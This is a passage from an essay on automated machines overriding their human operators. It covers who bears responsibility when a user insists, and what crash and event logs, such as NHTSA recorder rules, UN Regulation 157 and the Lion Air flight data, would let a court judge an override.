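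Transferring responsibility to the person who insists makes more sense when that person is a professional. A surgeon who insists on crossing a boundary knows the risks, usually has a moment to think, and carries insurance. If the risk is only to the machine, as when a passenger sends a taxi off-road, the cost of damage is easy to state in advance, though Slavkovik and colleagues ask who has the right to damage it. For ordinary users in an emergency, the machine could instead state the risk in one sentence, obey if the rules allow the person to insist, and record what happened. A court could later decide what the person understood, making allowance for the emergency.

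### Records of an override

None of these rules helps much if nobody can establish what happened. A log has to record the user's original command, the robot's command, and the weight given to each, because the machine's movements alone are not enough. If a wheelchair turned 15 degrees to the left, the user may have steered 15 degrees, or she may have steered 30 degrees while the robot averaged her command with its own plan to go straight.

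To judge whether the override was right, a court would also need to know:

- what the sensors detected and how the software interpreted it
- the reason for the override, such as a predicted collision, a sign of drunkenness or a low trust estimate, and the threshold that triggered it
- the software version and settings, and who last changed them
- any warning or explanation the operator received, and how she responded
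- whether she could have overridden the machine, and how long she had to do so
- earlier false alarms of the same kind, and what the manufacturer knew about them

Crash records need precise timing because the events are so close together. For years, US rules required crash recorders to store only the last five seconds before a crash, sampled twice a second. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 14 m between samples, so the record might not show whether the driver or the car braked first. In December 2024, NHTSA decided to extend the requirement to 20 seconds at ten samples a second.

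UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, comes closer to what a court needs. Cars approved under it must record each time the system reduces or suppresses the driver's input and each time the driver overrides the system. The time stamps need only be accurate to within a second, but the record must preserve the order of events. It doesn't have to include the reason for the override.

Good records can protect an operator from being blamed for what a machine did. The flight recorders on the Lion Air aircraft stored automatic and manual movements of the tail surface separately, so investigators could see that the pilots had kept trying to raise the nose while MCAS pushed it down. Without that distinction, the crash might have looked like poor flying.

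The manufacturer usually holds the data, which puts an injured person at a disadvantage. Under the new directive, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the claim looks plausible, and will presume the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. This helps only if the manufacturer kept the data. But a log of every trust estimate would also be a detailed record of the operator's mistakes, which an employer or insurer might want for other purposes. The machine could limit such uses by continuously overwriting its log and saving it only after an override, a collision or a request from the operator.

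Even a complete log leaves out what the operator saw and the sensors missed. If a driver swerved to avoid a fallen branch that the sensors didn't detect, the log will show a swerve with no apparent reason. She should be able to add her own account immediately, by speaking to the car or pressing a button that saves the camera images. Otherwise, the only evidence about the override will come from the machine that may have made the mistake.
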